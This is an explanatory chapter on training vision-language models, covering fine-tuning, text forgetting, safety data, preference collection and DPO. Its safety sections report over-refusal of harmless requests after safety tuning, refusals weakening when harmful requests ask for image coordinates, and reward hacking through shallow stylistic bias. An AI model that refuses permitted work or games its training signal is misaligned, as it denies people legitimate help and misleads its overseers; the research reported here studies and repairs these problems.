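Suppose an example has 256 visual tokens, a question of 12 tokens and an answer of 20. The software adds a stop token to mark the end of the answer, which makes 289 tokens. Only the 20 answer tokens and the stop token count towards the loss. Users will supply the image and the question, so the model doesn't need to learn to produce them. It must learn to produce the stop token, or it would keep writing after a complete answer. If the model gives each of the 21 tokens a probability of 0.5, the loss is 21 × 0.69, or about 14.6, and the whole answer has a probability of about one in two million.

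The other 268 tokens still affect the result, because every prediction depends on them. If slightly different visual tokens would have made the word "taxi" more probable, training adjusts the connector to produce tokens closer to those. The model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, even where it would have written something else. In a conversation with several questions, Liu and colleagues include the tokens of every answer in the loss, and each later answer can draw on the earlier turns.

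Averaging the loss can give short answers extra weight. Large training runs split each batch across many chips, and the software usually divides the loss by the number of answer tokens. If one chip holds 50 answer tokens and another holds 950, and each divides by its own total, a token on the first chip has 19 times as much influence as one on the second. Deitke and colleagues instead divide by the average number of answer tokens per chip, which would be 500 here, and report that their caption score can fall by 0.5 to 1 point without this correction.

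### Which parts to train

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages and kept the vision encoder frozen throughout. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images. The connector starts with random weights, so its early output is noise, and training the language model on that noise could damage a network that already works. They then trained the connector and the language model together for three passes over the 158,000 instruction examples. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a hundredth of its earlier value.

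Deitke and colleagues protected Molmo in much the same way without a separate connector stage. In pretraining, they gave the connector ten times the language model's learning rate. The connector also reached its full rate after 200 steps, while the other parts took 2,000, so it did much of its early learning while the other parts barely changed. Adding a connector stage with captions from the web did not change Molmo's average of 76.9 on the eleven tests, so the team skipped the stage to save time.

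Other developers still train the connector first. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage recipe for an open-weight Microsoft model. The connector stage uses only 2 million captioned images, and more brought no benefit. Most of the training happens in the second stage, which adjusts all three parts. The last stage adds long documents, requests with several images, and safety data.

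The table gives the learning rates in millionths, with Molmo's taken from a version with about 7 billion weights.

| Model and stage | Parts trained | Examples | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | Connector | 595,000 | 2,000 |
| LLaVA, instructions | Connector, language model | 158,000 | 20 |
| Molmo, captions | All | 712,000 images | Connector 200, language model 20, encoder 6 |
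| Molmo, instructions | All | Mixture of PixMo and older datasets | Connector 5, language model 10, encoder 5 |
| Phi-4, captions | Connector | 2 million | 1,000 |
| Phi-4, instructions | All | 62.8 million | 20 |
| Phi-4, long inputs and safety | All | 3.2 million | 0.7 |

Learning rates also depend on batch size and other settings, so comparing the stages of one model is more informative than comparing different models. All three teams used high rates only for an untrained connector and much lower rates for networks that were already trained. A team with good captions can probably skip the connector stage, though it takes so little compute that keeping it does no harm.

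### Several questions about one image

Many datasets have several questions per image. VQA v2.0, for example, has about five, so treating each question as a separate example means encoding the same image about five times. Deitke and colleagues instead put the image's tokens into the sequence once, followed by all the questions and answers. They also apply a mask that lets each question and its answer use the image but not the other questions and answers.

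With the token counts from the earlier example, five separate examples would take 5 × 289, or 1,445 tokens, while packing them together takes 256 + 5 × 33, or 421. The mask prevents the model from using one answer to work out another. Without it, the model could answer "What colour is the taxi?" by copying "yellow" from an earlier answer instead of using the image. A real conversation doesn't need this mask, because a follow-up question may refer to an earlier answer.

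For Molmo's mixture, packing cut the number of images to process by two-thirds and the training time by more than half, while making sequences only 25% longer.

### Long inputs and written-out reasoning

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes supervised fine-tuning on 1.2 million examples, a third of them text-only, in two phases to save computation. The first phase allows about 32,000 tokens per example. The second allows about 256,000 and mixes the shorter examples with whole textbooks, technical documents of several hundred pages and videos of up to two hours.

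The developers also prepare separate data for two versions of the model, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. About half of the reasoning data is text-only, and they keep mainly problems that baseline models often got wrong or needed long answers to solve.

Aneja and colleagues trained a single model to answer either directly or with written-out reasoning. About 20% of their training examples include reasoning, mostly for mathematics and science, and a marker at the start of each answer shows which kind it is. The model chooses the marker unless a user sets it. Forcing the model to reason raised its score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, from 44.9 to 53.1, but lowered its score on AI2D, the diagram test mentioned earlier, from 84.8 to 79.7. The model did better on average when it chose for itself, but its MathVerse score suggests that it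 answers directly too often on problems that need reasoning.

### Lost text skills

The simplest sign of forgetting is a VLM that scores lower on text-only tests than the language model it was built from. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, its original language model. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 49.0 on two text benchmarks, down from Vicuna's 55.5.

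The usual fix is to include text-only examples in the mixture. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied how many to include by fine-tuning the same models on 186,000 examples each time and changing only the text-only share. They took two of the shares, 6% and 25%, from the recipes of LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-1, another open VLM. These are the results for a model with 3 billion weights. CosmosQA tests commonsense reading comprehension.

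| Text-only share | CosmosQA | Average of 8 text tests | Average of 5 image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 67.8 | 58.8 | 42.6 |
| 6% | 47.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| 25% | 59.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 |
| 75% | 64.8 | 64.5 | 59.1 |

With 6% text in the training mixture, the model lost 20 points on CosmosQA, yet its average over the text tests hardly changed. Gains on other tests offset the loss, because the starting model had no instruction tuning of any kind. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the starting model scored 24, about the same as guessing among four options, and every mixture raised that to between 45 and 49. A team that looks only at the average can therefore miss a serious loss in one skill.

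More surprisingly, replacing most of the image examples with text didn't lower the image scores much. In the larger model, with 8 billion weights, the mixture with 75% text scored 62.3 on images and the one with 25% text scored 62.6. A model can evidently learn some of what image questions require, such as general knowledge and following instructions, from text. Text examples also take less compute, since each image adds 576 visual tokens. The 75% mixture had only about half as many tokens as the 6% one.

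The five image tests don't include captioning or reading printed text, so a team building a document reader shouldn't copy the 75% text share. A smaller share may be enough anyway. When Tu and colleagues raised the share in steps, scores on both kinds of test rose sharply with the first 12.5% of text. Image scores later peaked, then declined slightly.

Molmo also lost a little on text benchmarks compared with its language model, and Deitke and colleagues found that additional text-only data could make up for the loss. The largest Qwen3-VL model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, so forgetting is avoidable. But Qwen3-VL's pretraining also included large amounts of text, so its SFT mixture alone can't explain the result.

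### Curt answers and ignored formats

SFT teaches the style of the target answers along with their content, including the curt style of older question sets. Some of these sets also have their own answer formats. DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, requires the document's exact words, and ChartQA requires numbers without commas.

Molmo's tags for older datasets help because the model is trained on answers in different styles. If the same kind of question sometimes has the target "2" and sometimes a full sentence, minimizing the loss makes the model split its probability between them. With a tag such as "vqa2:" in front of the question, the model can predict the style from the prompt. Deitke and colleagues left the tag off the examples closest to ordinary use, including captions and the AskModelAnything questions, so the model writes in the fuller style when there is no tag.

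Molmo learns to count by pointing, but many "how many" questions in AskModelAnything have answers without points. Molmo's developers added an instruction such as "Answer without points" to these questions so that the model wouldn't learn to stop pointing in general.

Tags make test scores harder to interpret. Molmo's benchmark results mostly use the tags, while its human ratings do not, so the two describe different styles of answer. Ordinary instructions are more useful to people who don't know the tags. Aneja and colleagues rewrote existing question-answer pairs so that the question asked for a particular format and the answer used it. This gave the model practice in following instructions without requiring new images.

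Fine-tuning on conversational answers can cause the opposite problem. Shiono and colleagues asked models to classify a film review and allowed only the outputs "positive" and "negative". Llama 2-Chat, a text-only language model, answered "positive". After tuning on LLaVA's instruction data, the resulting VLM answered "The sentiment of the movie review is positive". This answer has the right sentiment but breaks the instruction, and it scores 0.29 instead of 1 because the scoring method counts both the words that match the required label and the superfluous ones.

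To find the cause, they made two sets of 5,000 examples about the same photographs. In one set, each request specifies an output format and the answer is meant to follow it. The other set has the same questions without the format instruction, and ordinary answers. Models tuned on either set followed instructions less well than the original language model, but the decline was smaller with format instructions in the training data. The same difference appeared when captions replaced the photographs, so the difference depends more on the requests and answers than on the images.

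Shiono and colleagues then added the 5,000 format examples to LLaVA's data, where they made up about 3% of the total. This improved the scores of VLMs built on two language models. With Llama 2-Chat, the share of required label words that appeared somewhere in the output rose from 49.9% to 59.8%. With the newer Llama 3.1, it rose only from 66.9% to 67.4%, so most of the improvement there came from leaving out unnecessary words. Scores on LLaVA-Bench's more varied images fell by 1 point with Llama 2-Chat and rose by 3.6 with Llama 3.1.

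The experiment measures only whether a model outputs the right label, which is a narrow kind of instruction following. The fix is still worth including because it is easy to make. If every request in the training mixture leaves the format open, nothing in the training reinforces following format instructions.

### Weakened refusals

Most chat models learn to refuse harmful requests before developers connect them to a vision encoder. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) describes the loss of this behaviour during fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting, the general term for losing old skills while learning new ones.

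Zong and colleagues measured how visual fine-tuning affects refusals using XSTest, a set of text-only questions, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of the harmful ones, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 26.5%. A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe. Retraining without them lowered the figure to 22.5%, so harmful examples explain only part of the change. Ordinary visual examples also seem to weaken refusals, probably because they train the model to answer every time.

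To restore refusals, the team built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 request-answer pairs written by GPT-4V. Each of the 1,023 harmless images comes with one harmless request to answer and one harmful request to refuse, so the picture alone doesn't determine whether the model should refuse. The 977 harmful images each have one request, and its answer explains what is wrong.

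The table shows how LLaVA-1.5 changed after fine-tuning on VLGuard, alone or with 5,000 ordinary examples. Each figure is the percentage of requests the model answered. The first column should be high and the other two low.

| Training data | Harmless questions that sound harmful | Harmful requests, harmless image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 91.2 | 87.5 | 72.6 |
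| VLGuard alone | 41.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| VLGuard and LLaVA examples | 80.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| VLGuard and text-only examples | 81.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Fine-tuning on VLGuard alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Adding the ordinary examples prevented most of these refusals, and it made little difference whether the examples contained images. Fine-tuning with these examples took less than an hour on two A100 chips. In a small comparison, three people judged the tuned model's answers to harmless requests to be about as good as the original's.

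The near-zero figures probably make the model look somewhat safer than it is, because the same process produced VLGuard's training and test examples. But even when trained without any privacy examples, the model refused harmful images that violated people's privacy, so it learned more than which topics to refuse. Safety data without images worked much less well, reducing compliance with harmful requests about harmless images only from 87.5% to 85.1%.

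Later results with newer models are less encouraging. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight reasoning version of Qwen3-VL on VLGuard. Its safety scores, already between 88 and 94 out of 100, rose by at most about 8 points. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that may look suspicious, its refusal rate rose from 27.0% to 98.3%. VLGuard's answers contain no long reasoning, which may make them a poor fit for a reasoning model, but the experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

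Two studies of text-only models suggest how this over-refusal arises. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes it to harmless cues in the harmful training requests. For example, if "kill" appears mostly in requests the model is trained to refuse, the model can learn to refuse because of the word itself. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement from the explanation that follows it, and finds that the statement itself is a significant cause of false refusals. Both findings support including harmless training examples that closely resemble the harmful ones.

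In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a point or a box on an image. All five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused less often when asked to mark a place in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of one set of requests when asked for words but only 9.7% when asked for a box. This gap matters because a robot or a program that operates a computer may act on the coordinates directly.

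They repaired the gap by training on a mixture of refusals, harmless requests and ordinary locating tasks. For the harmless requests, the target was the model's own answer from before this training, if it was correct. On the same set of harmful requests, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of box requests rose to 96.5%, while its accuracy at ordinary pointing stayed at about 65%. Refusals on MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 24.7%, a notable side effect but far smaller than the one in the VLGuard experiment.

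Leaving out parts of the mixture showed what each was for:

- With safety examples only in question form, refusals of harmful box requests fell to 1.8%, below the starting point.
- With safety examples only in box form, the model refused harmful requests in both forms, but its refusals on MOSSBench rose to 55.0%.
- Without the harmless requests, it refused every harmless box request in one of the control sets.
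- Without any examples that contained coordinates, its pointing accuracy fell to 6.7%.

The training data therefore needs examples of both refusals and harmless answers in each form of output that the model can produce. Aneja and colleagues included VLGuard and several other safety datasets in their last training stage. In their automated tests, the model still produced unsafe output in 4.5% of cases with images, compared with 1.4% for text alone.

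### No answer is ever marked wrong

All of these repairs add more good answers, because SFT has no other way to correct a model. Suppose the target is "The man is ironing on a taxi", and just before the last word the model gives "taxi" a probability of 0.5, "cab" 0.3 and "boat" 0.2. The loss raises the score of "taxi" and lowers the scores of the other words in proportion to their current probabilities, so it lowers the correct word "cab" more than the wrong word "boat". Other examples may have "cab" as the target and raise its score again, but none of them marks "boat" as a mistake.

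The model also never has to continue from its own errors in training, because the earlier words it is given are always correct. In use, it continues from whatever it has written, so if it writes "boat" by mistake, it may well go on to describe a harbour.

The same limit applies to written-out reasoning. Rong and colleagues note that SFT trains a model to imitate the text of the reasoning without evaluating whether it is correct or safe, so the model can learn to produce convincing steps that don't support its conclusion. Likewise, training on a helpful answer about the Python process makes that answer more probable, but it doesn't teach the model that its own refusal was the error. Teaching that requires answers the model produced and a judgement of which are better.

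## Collecting preferences between answers

To build preference pairs, a person or a model can pick the better answer, correct the mistakes in an answer, or score several answers at once. The choice of judge and method determines what a pair costs and how clearly it shows what made one answer better.

### Picking the better answer

The simplest task for a labeller is to read two answers and choose one. For LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues took 10,000 LLaVA conversations that they had kept out of fine-tuning. Their fine-tuned model wrote new versions of the last answer in each conversation, with some randomness so that the versions differed. Crowdworkers compared these versions for about $3,000 in total, or 30 cents per comparison.

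The labelling instructions put honesty about the image before helpfulness, and honesty includes admitting uncertainty. "I can't tell from the photo" therefore ranks above a detailed, useful answer with one wrong colour, so the labels themselves can favour cautious answers.

Annotators can choose between whole answers quickly, but their choices reveal little about why they preferred one. In their work on RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about long answers with different strengths and flaws. Both answers may also be wrong. If both misread a clock, annotators can pick the closer guess, but the comparison doesn't give the model the right time.

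### Correcting the wrong words

Yu and colleagues instead asked people to rewrite only the wrong parts of an answer. The corrected version became the preferred answer and the original became the rejected one. They collected 1,400 such pairs, using answers from Muffin, the VLM they wanted to improve. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

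They explain the advantage by splitting the difference Y between two answers into three parts:

Y = Yₚ + Yₛ + Yₙ

Yₚ is the true preference, such as getting the facts right. Yₛ is shallow bias, features that happen to be common in preferred answers but that people don't care about. Yₙ is noise, the many ways of wording the same thing. A model that learns the shallow bias can score well without improving, which is reward hacking. With noise, the model needs more examples to find the true preference, but it isn't pushed in a wrong direction.

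Suppose a photograph shows a woman with one dog outside a pharmacy, and a model writes:

"A woman in a red coat is walking two dogs past a bakery."

With whole-answer choice, the preferred alternative might be "In this lively street scene, a lady strolls past a pharmacy with her dog." It has the right number of dogs and the right shop, which is the true preference. Writing "lady strolls" for "woman is walking" is noise. If many preferred answers happen to open with "In this lively street scene", that phrase becomes a shallow bias, and the model may learn to use it everywhere. A corrected answer avoids both problems:

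"A woman in a red coat is walking **one dog** past **a pharmacy**."

Everything else is identical, so only the dog and the shop can explain the preference. Correction may still leave some shallow bias. For example, if annotators often fix an invented object by deleting it, the preferred answers will tend to be shorter.

Training on 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as training on roughly ten times as many of Sun and colleagues' choices between whole answers. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of corrections, because they also matched the mistakes of the model being trained more closely. The corrected answers came from that model, Muffin, while the answers in Sun and colleagues' data came from a version of LLaVA.

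### Scoring, ranking and giving reasons

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked much more of their annotators in *MM-RLHF*. They started with 10 million candidate requests, mostly from existing datasets. About 84% of the image requests called for short answers, so they rebalanced the mix to four long-answer and five short-answer requests for every multiple-choice question. They then sorted the images into 100 groups by similarity and sampled from every group. This left 30,000 requests, including about 4,200 on videos and 2,000 on safety.

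Four strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each image request, and three models answered each video request. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, writing down their reasons and ranking the answers. Eight multimodal researchers checked the quality of their work. Four ranked answers can form six pairs, and the dataset has more than 120,000 pairs.

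A request with long answers took more than 8 minutes on average, although the paper's appendix gives 6. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, 8 minutes costs $2, or 33 cents for each of six pairs, which is close to what Sun and colleagues paid per comparison. The six pairs provide less information than six separate comparisons, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But the team also gets the scores and the written reasons, which can help train a reward model.

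Tied answers would normally produce no preference pair. When all the answers were equally poor, the annotator wrote a correct one as the preferred answer. When they were equally good, the annotator made a worse version with a deliberate error. If every model correctly counts seven boats in a harbour, the annotator can supply "five" as the rejected answer. This makes the tied requests usable, but a human-written answer may stand out by its style, and an invented error may be one that no model would make.

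### Letting a model judge

In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with GPT-4V. They collected 80,258 requests, more than half of them from LLaVA's data and SVIT, and had each one answered by four models from a pool of twelve. GPT-4V scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. For each answer, they averaged the three scores, then paired any two answers to the same request whose averages differed, which gave up to six pairs per request.

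Averaging scores can hide the most important difference between two answers. If one answer scores 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another scores 3, 5 and 5, both average 4.33, so the pair counts as a tie and is dropped from the data. Annotators following Sun and colleagues' instructions would have chosen the more faithful answer.

GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models in the pool. It gave its own answers an average score of 4.70 and those of the next-best model 3.98. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may favour its own style and detailed answers, though it may well have been that much better in 2023. They also noticed that helpfulness and faithfulness scores had similar distributions, perhaps because an answer that seems helpful also seems accurate.

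A weaker judge can do well if the task is easier. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, used open models to check answers one claim at a time:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
2. It turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. An open VLM looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no".
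4. The software counts the claims for which "no" is more probable. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one.

If the judge rejects one of six claims in answer A and three of six in answer B, A scores −1 and B scores −3, so A is preferred. A vague answer with no checkable claims would score 0, the highest possible score, so the method could reward answers that say little. Yu and colleagues partly prevent this by dropping pairs with very short preferred answers until the preferred and rejected answers have almost the same average length.

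They also asked people whether the preferred answer in each pair was at least as good as the rejected one:

| Judge | What it judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion weights | Separate claims | 96.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion weights | Whole answers | 66.7% |
| OmniLMM, 12 billion weights | Separate claims | 90.0% |
| GPT-4V, in Silkie's data | Whole answers | 92.3% |

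Splitting the answers raised the same model's agreement by 30 points. With claims to check, even the 12-billion-weight model came close to GPT-4V.

Labelling with open models still takes a lot of computing. For a student model with 7 billion weights, collecting the data took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 chips, while training took 6. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the labels cost about $770. The project used 16,000 requests with at most two pairs each, so each pair cost at least 2.4 cents on average. That minimum is less than a tenth of the price of a human comparison.

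### Making one answer worse on purpose

A team can also skip the judging by producing an answer that should be worse. This is how He and colleagues built VC-IFDPO, a set of 10,000 pairs, from their VC-IFInstruct examples. The existing answer in each example is the preferred one, and they made the rejected answers in two ways.

One way to produce a rejected answer is to drop some of the constraints from the request. If the request is to describe the pedestrians and ignore the vehicles, the model is asked only to describe the pedestrians, and it will probably mention the vehicles too. Another way is to cover or edit the parts of the image that the request is about. If the pedestrians are hidden, the model has to guess what they are doing, and its guess becomes the rejected answer.

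Neither method guarantees a worse answer, because a model may leave out the bus without being told to, or guess correctly that the pedestrians are crossing the road. Two annotators checked 200 pairs, and both preferred the intended answer in 80% of them. Some of the other 40 may be close calls, but a team that trains on all the pairs will include a fair number of doubtful labels.

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses altered images to find out which objects a particular model tends to hallucinate. An object detector finds an object, such as the sink in a kitchen, and the software covers it until the detector no longer detects it. The model then describes the altered image ten times. If at least five of the descriptions mention a sink, the image goes into the dataset, because the model is evidently inferring the sink from the rest of the kitchen.

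The same model then writes both answers about the altered image. They begin with the same text and differ in one sentence, which names an absent object in the rejected answer and only visible ones in the preferred answer. This isolates the mistake almost as neatly as a human correction does, and it needs no paid annotator. However, the labels depend on the detector's output, so detection errors produce wrong labels. The method also covers only 80 types of object and can't correct a wrong colour or a misread sign.

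### Preferences about safety

Ordinary requests produce few useful preferences about safety. In Silkie's data, all twelve models averaged at least 4 out of 5 for ethics, mostly because the requests gave them little opportunity to do harm. Li and colleagues call the lack of safety data a main limitation and suggest adding requests designed to provoke harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues included such requests in MM-RLHF. Besides material from VLGuard, they prepared 850 examples about jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), privacy, discrimination, hacking, violence and self-harm. They added 500 images with small alterations designed to mislead a model, and checked by hand that these made an open VLM hallucinate.

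Safety labels also need to account for helpfulness, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. SPA-VL, another preference dataset, covers both. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) use it in *Beyond Reward Scoring* to test models as judges. They train their own models on 30,000 pairs about helpfulness and 9,369 about safety.

Safety preferences seem especially hard for a model to reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues gave their reward model the annotators' comments on each answer, its scores matched the human ranking on only 69% of the safety pairs, compared with at least 92% in every other category. The annotators may not have explained in their comments how they weighed a cautious refusal against a helpful answer, though the test involved only a few safety requests.

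### Are people better judges than models?

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review of methods for language models, repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. People make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many labels. A model that has learned to associate kitchens with clocks will repeatedly favour answers that mention a clock that isn't in the image, and collecting more labels from it won't correct the error. People can share biases too, such as a liking for confident answers, so the description is only a rough guide.

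Zhang and colleagues provide the best direct evidence for using human labels. They tested GPT-4o on 170 pairs from their dataset, with the human rankings as the correct answers. GPT-4o ranked 74% of the pairs correctly (guessing would give 50%), and ranked every pair correctly for only half of the requests. Some of its failures came from faulty questions. One geometry problem asked for the length of a side without giving enough information to calculate it. The annotators noticed this, but GPT-4o gave the top rank to an answer that calculated a length anyway.

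GPT-4o judged 95% of the pairs with long answers correctly, but only 56% of those with short answers. This is surprising because Zhang and colleagues argue that people are especially valuable for long answers, where small errors are easy to miss. A short answer often depends on a single fact, so a judge that misreads the image has nothing else to base its choice on. Each category had only about ten requests, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a team should still check its judge separately on each kind of question.

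Agreement figures from different projects are hard to compare. Li and colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4V on 83.1% of 100 comparisons from Silkie's data, while the RLAIF-V project reported 92.3% for the same dataset. RLAIF-V counted a pair as correct even when people found the two answers equally good, which probably explains much of the gap.

Li and colleagues also trained the same model on 1,400 pairs from either Silkie or RLHF-V. Silkie's GPT-4V labels improved general skills more, while RLHF-V's human corrections reduced hallucination but lowered some other scores. The difference reflects the range of the requests more than the choice of judge, because RLHF-V's data deal only with hallucination.

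GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges are probably better. In the 2026 checks by He and colleagues and the developers of VISA, described earlier, people agreed with about 90% or more of a model's judgements, but the model only had to judge whether an answer met given constraints. A judge seems to do better when it checks one thing at a time, as with RLAIF-V's separate claims.

Researchers still treat human labels as the standard for open-ended comparisons. Zou and colleagues train two copies of Qwen3-VL to discuss which of two answers is better, and reward them for reaching the human choice. They show every pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The training improved judgement at all three model sizes tested, from 2 to 8 billion parameters. Using human labels to train better model judges is probably a better use of an annotation budget than having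 people label every pair.

### Why a model's own answers help

Many of the methods above use answers from the model being trained. Training is called on-policy when those answers are sampled from the model's current version. The rejected answers then contain mistakes that the model actually makes.

The preferred answer matters too. Yu and colleagues tested this for RLAIF-V by training LLaVA-1.5 on three sets of pairs based on RLHF-V's requests. The last column gives the share of the model's descriptions on Object HalBench that mentioned an absent object. Before this training, the share was 54.5%.

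| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5's own | LLaVA-1.5's own | 10.1% |
| Human corrections from RLHF-V | LLaVA-1.5's own | 25.7% |
| Human corrections from RLHF-V | The uncorrected originals | 28.5% |

The human corrections were more accurate than LLaVA-1.5's own best answers, but training on them worked less well. Yu and colleagues suspect shallow bias. A correction has almost the same wording as the answer it corrects but differs throughout from an answer LLaVA-1.5 wrote, so the model can tell the two apart by style without learning which facts are wrong. When both answers come from the same model with the same settings, style distinguishes them much less. The two answers in each pair in the last row do share most of their wording, but the mistakes come from other models and don't closely match LLaVA-1.5's.

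A compromise is to have a stronger model make small changes to the student's answers. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes OPA-DPO, a method in which GPT-4V does this. The preferred answer then contains facts the student missed but stays close to the student's usual wording.

MM-RLHF provides evidence on the other side. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision-7B answer each request eight times, then used reward models to rank the answers and form training pairs. Training on these pairs worked much less well than training on human-labelled answers from other models. One reason is that all eight answers to hard multiple-choice questions were sometimes wrong, so ranking them could not provide a good example. If a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly, at least one of eight independent attempts will be right 94% of the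 time. If the chance is 2%, that falls to 15%.

The other reason they give is that the reward models could not reliably identify the better answers on unfamiliar subjects such as charts and mathematics. Because the experiment changed both the source of the answers and the judge, it doesn't show that a model's own answers are worse training material. A model's own answers seem to work best where some of them are right and the judge can identify which, as with descriptions of everyday photographs. For problems beyond the model's ability, the preferred answer has to come from a person or a stronger model.

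Preference pairs made from one model's answers can still help train another. In the RLAIF-V project, pairs made from OmniLMM's answers also reduced hallucination in four other models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM. A team with little money can therefore start with a public dataset and collect new pairs for the mistakes that remain.

Even preference pairs built from a model's own answers go out of date, because training changes what the model writes. If it has stopped describing clocks that aren't in the image, more pairs about clocks teach it little, and a new kind of error may not appear in the data at all. For RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues therefore collected pairs in four rounds. In each round, the latest version of the model answered 4,000 requests, the judge checked its claims, and the model trained on the resulting pairs.

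## Training directly on preference pairs

The simplest way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023 for text-only models. Unlike RLHF, it needs no separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the pairs, much as supervised fine-tuning trains it on target answers.

### From a preference to a loss

Suppose every answer has a reward r, a number that is higher for better answers. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a judge preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

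P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

RLHF looks for a model p whose answers earn high rewards without drifting far from the reference model p_ref, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training. It maximises the average, over answers that p writes, of

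r(y) − β · log[p(y | v, x) / p_ref(y | v, x)]

As before, v stands for the image and x for the request. The logarithm, or log-ratio, is positive when p gives an answer more probability than the reference model does, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible p has an exact formula:

p*(y | v, x) = p_ref(y | v, x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(v, x)

This multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

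Substituting p* into the expression above gives β · log Z − β · log(p/p*). The first term doesn't depend on p. The average of log(p/p*) over answers sampled from p is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is best and any other model does worse.

In a simplified version of the refrigerator question, only two answers are possible. The reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No, but there are strawberries and some yogurt" a probability of 0.4. With rewards of 0 and 0.1 and β = 0.1, the factors are 1 and 2.72, the products are 0.6 and 1.09, and their sum, Z, is 1.69. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. A real model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute Z.

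DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log[p(y | v, x) / p_ref(y | v, x)] + β · log Z(v, x)

The last term is unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a given image and request. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels it and leaves the margin:

margin = β · (log-ratio of y⁺ − log-ratio of y⁻)

The loss is −log σ(margin), the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice under the Bradley–Terry model. Computing it requires only running the trained model and the reference model on the two answers.

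At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is then about 7 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47.

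Each pair pushes on the log-ratios with strength β · σ(−margin). This strength shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.050 to 0.038 in the example, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin gradually stop affecting it.

### Giving corrected words more weight

Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a wrong word counts no more than an "and". For RLHF-V, whose pairs come from human corrections, Yu and colleagues changed the sum to count corrected segments more:

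score = (sum over unchanged tokens + γ · sum over corrected tokens) / N

Here the sums are over log-probabilities, and γ is 5. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected tokens. Dividing by N limits the effect of an answer's length. In "A woman in a red coat is walking one dog past a pharmacy", 4 of the 13 words are corrections. If each word is one token, the corrections carry 31% of the weight in plain DPO and 69% in the weighted version.

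Training took less than an hour on eight A100 chips. RLHF-V's headline result, a 34.8% relative reduction in the base model's hallucination rate, covers only errors about objects. In the human evaluation of 146 answers, the share with an object error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with any error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of about 26%.

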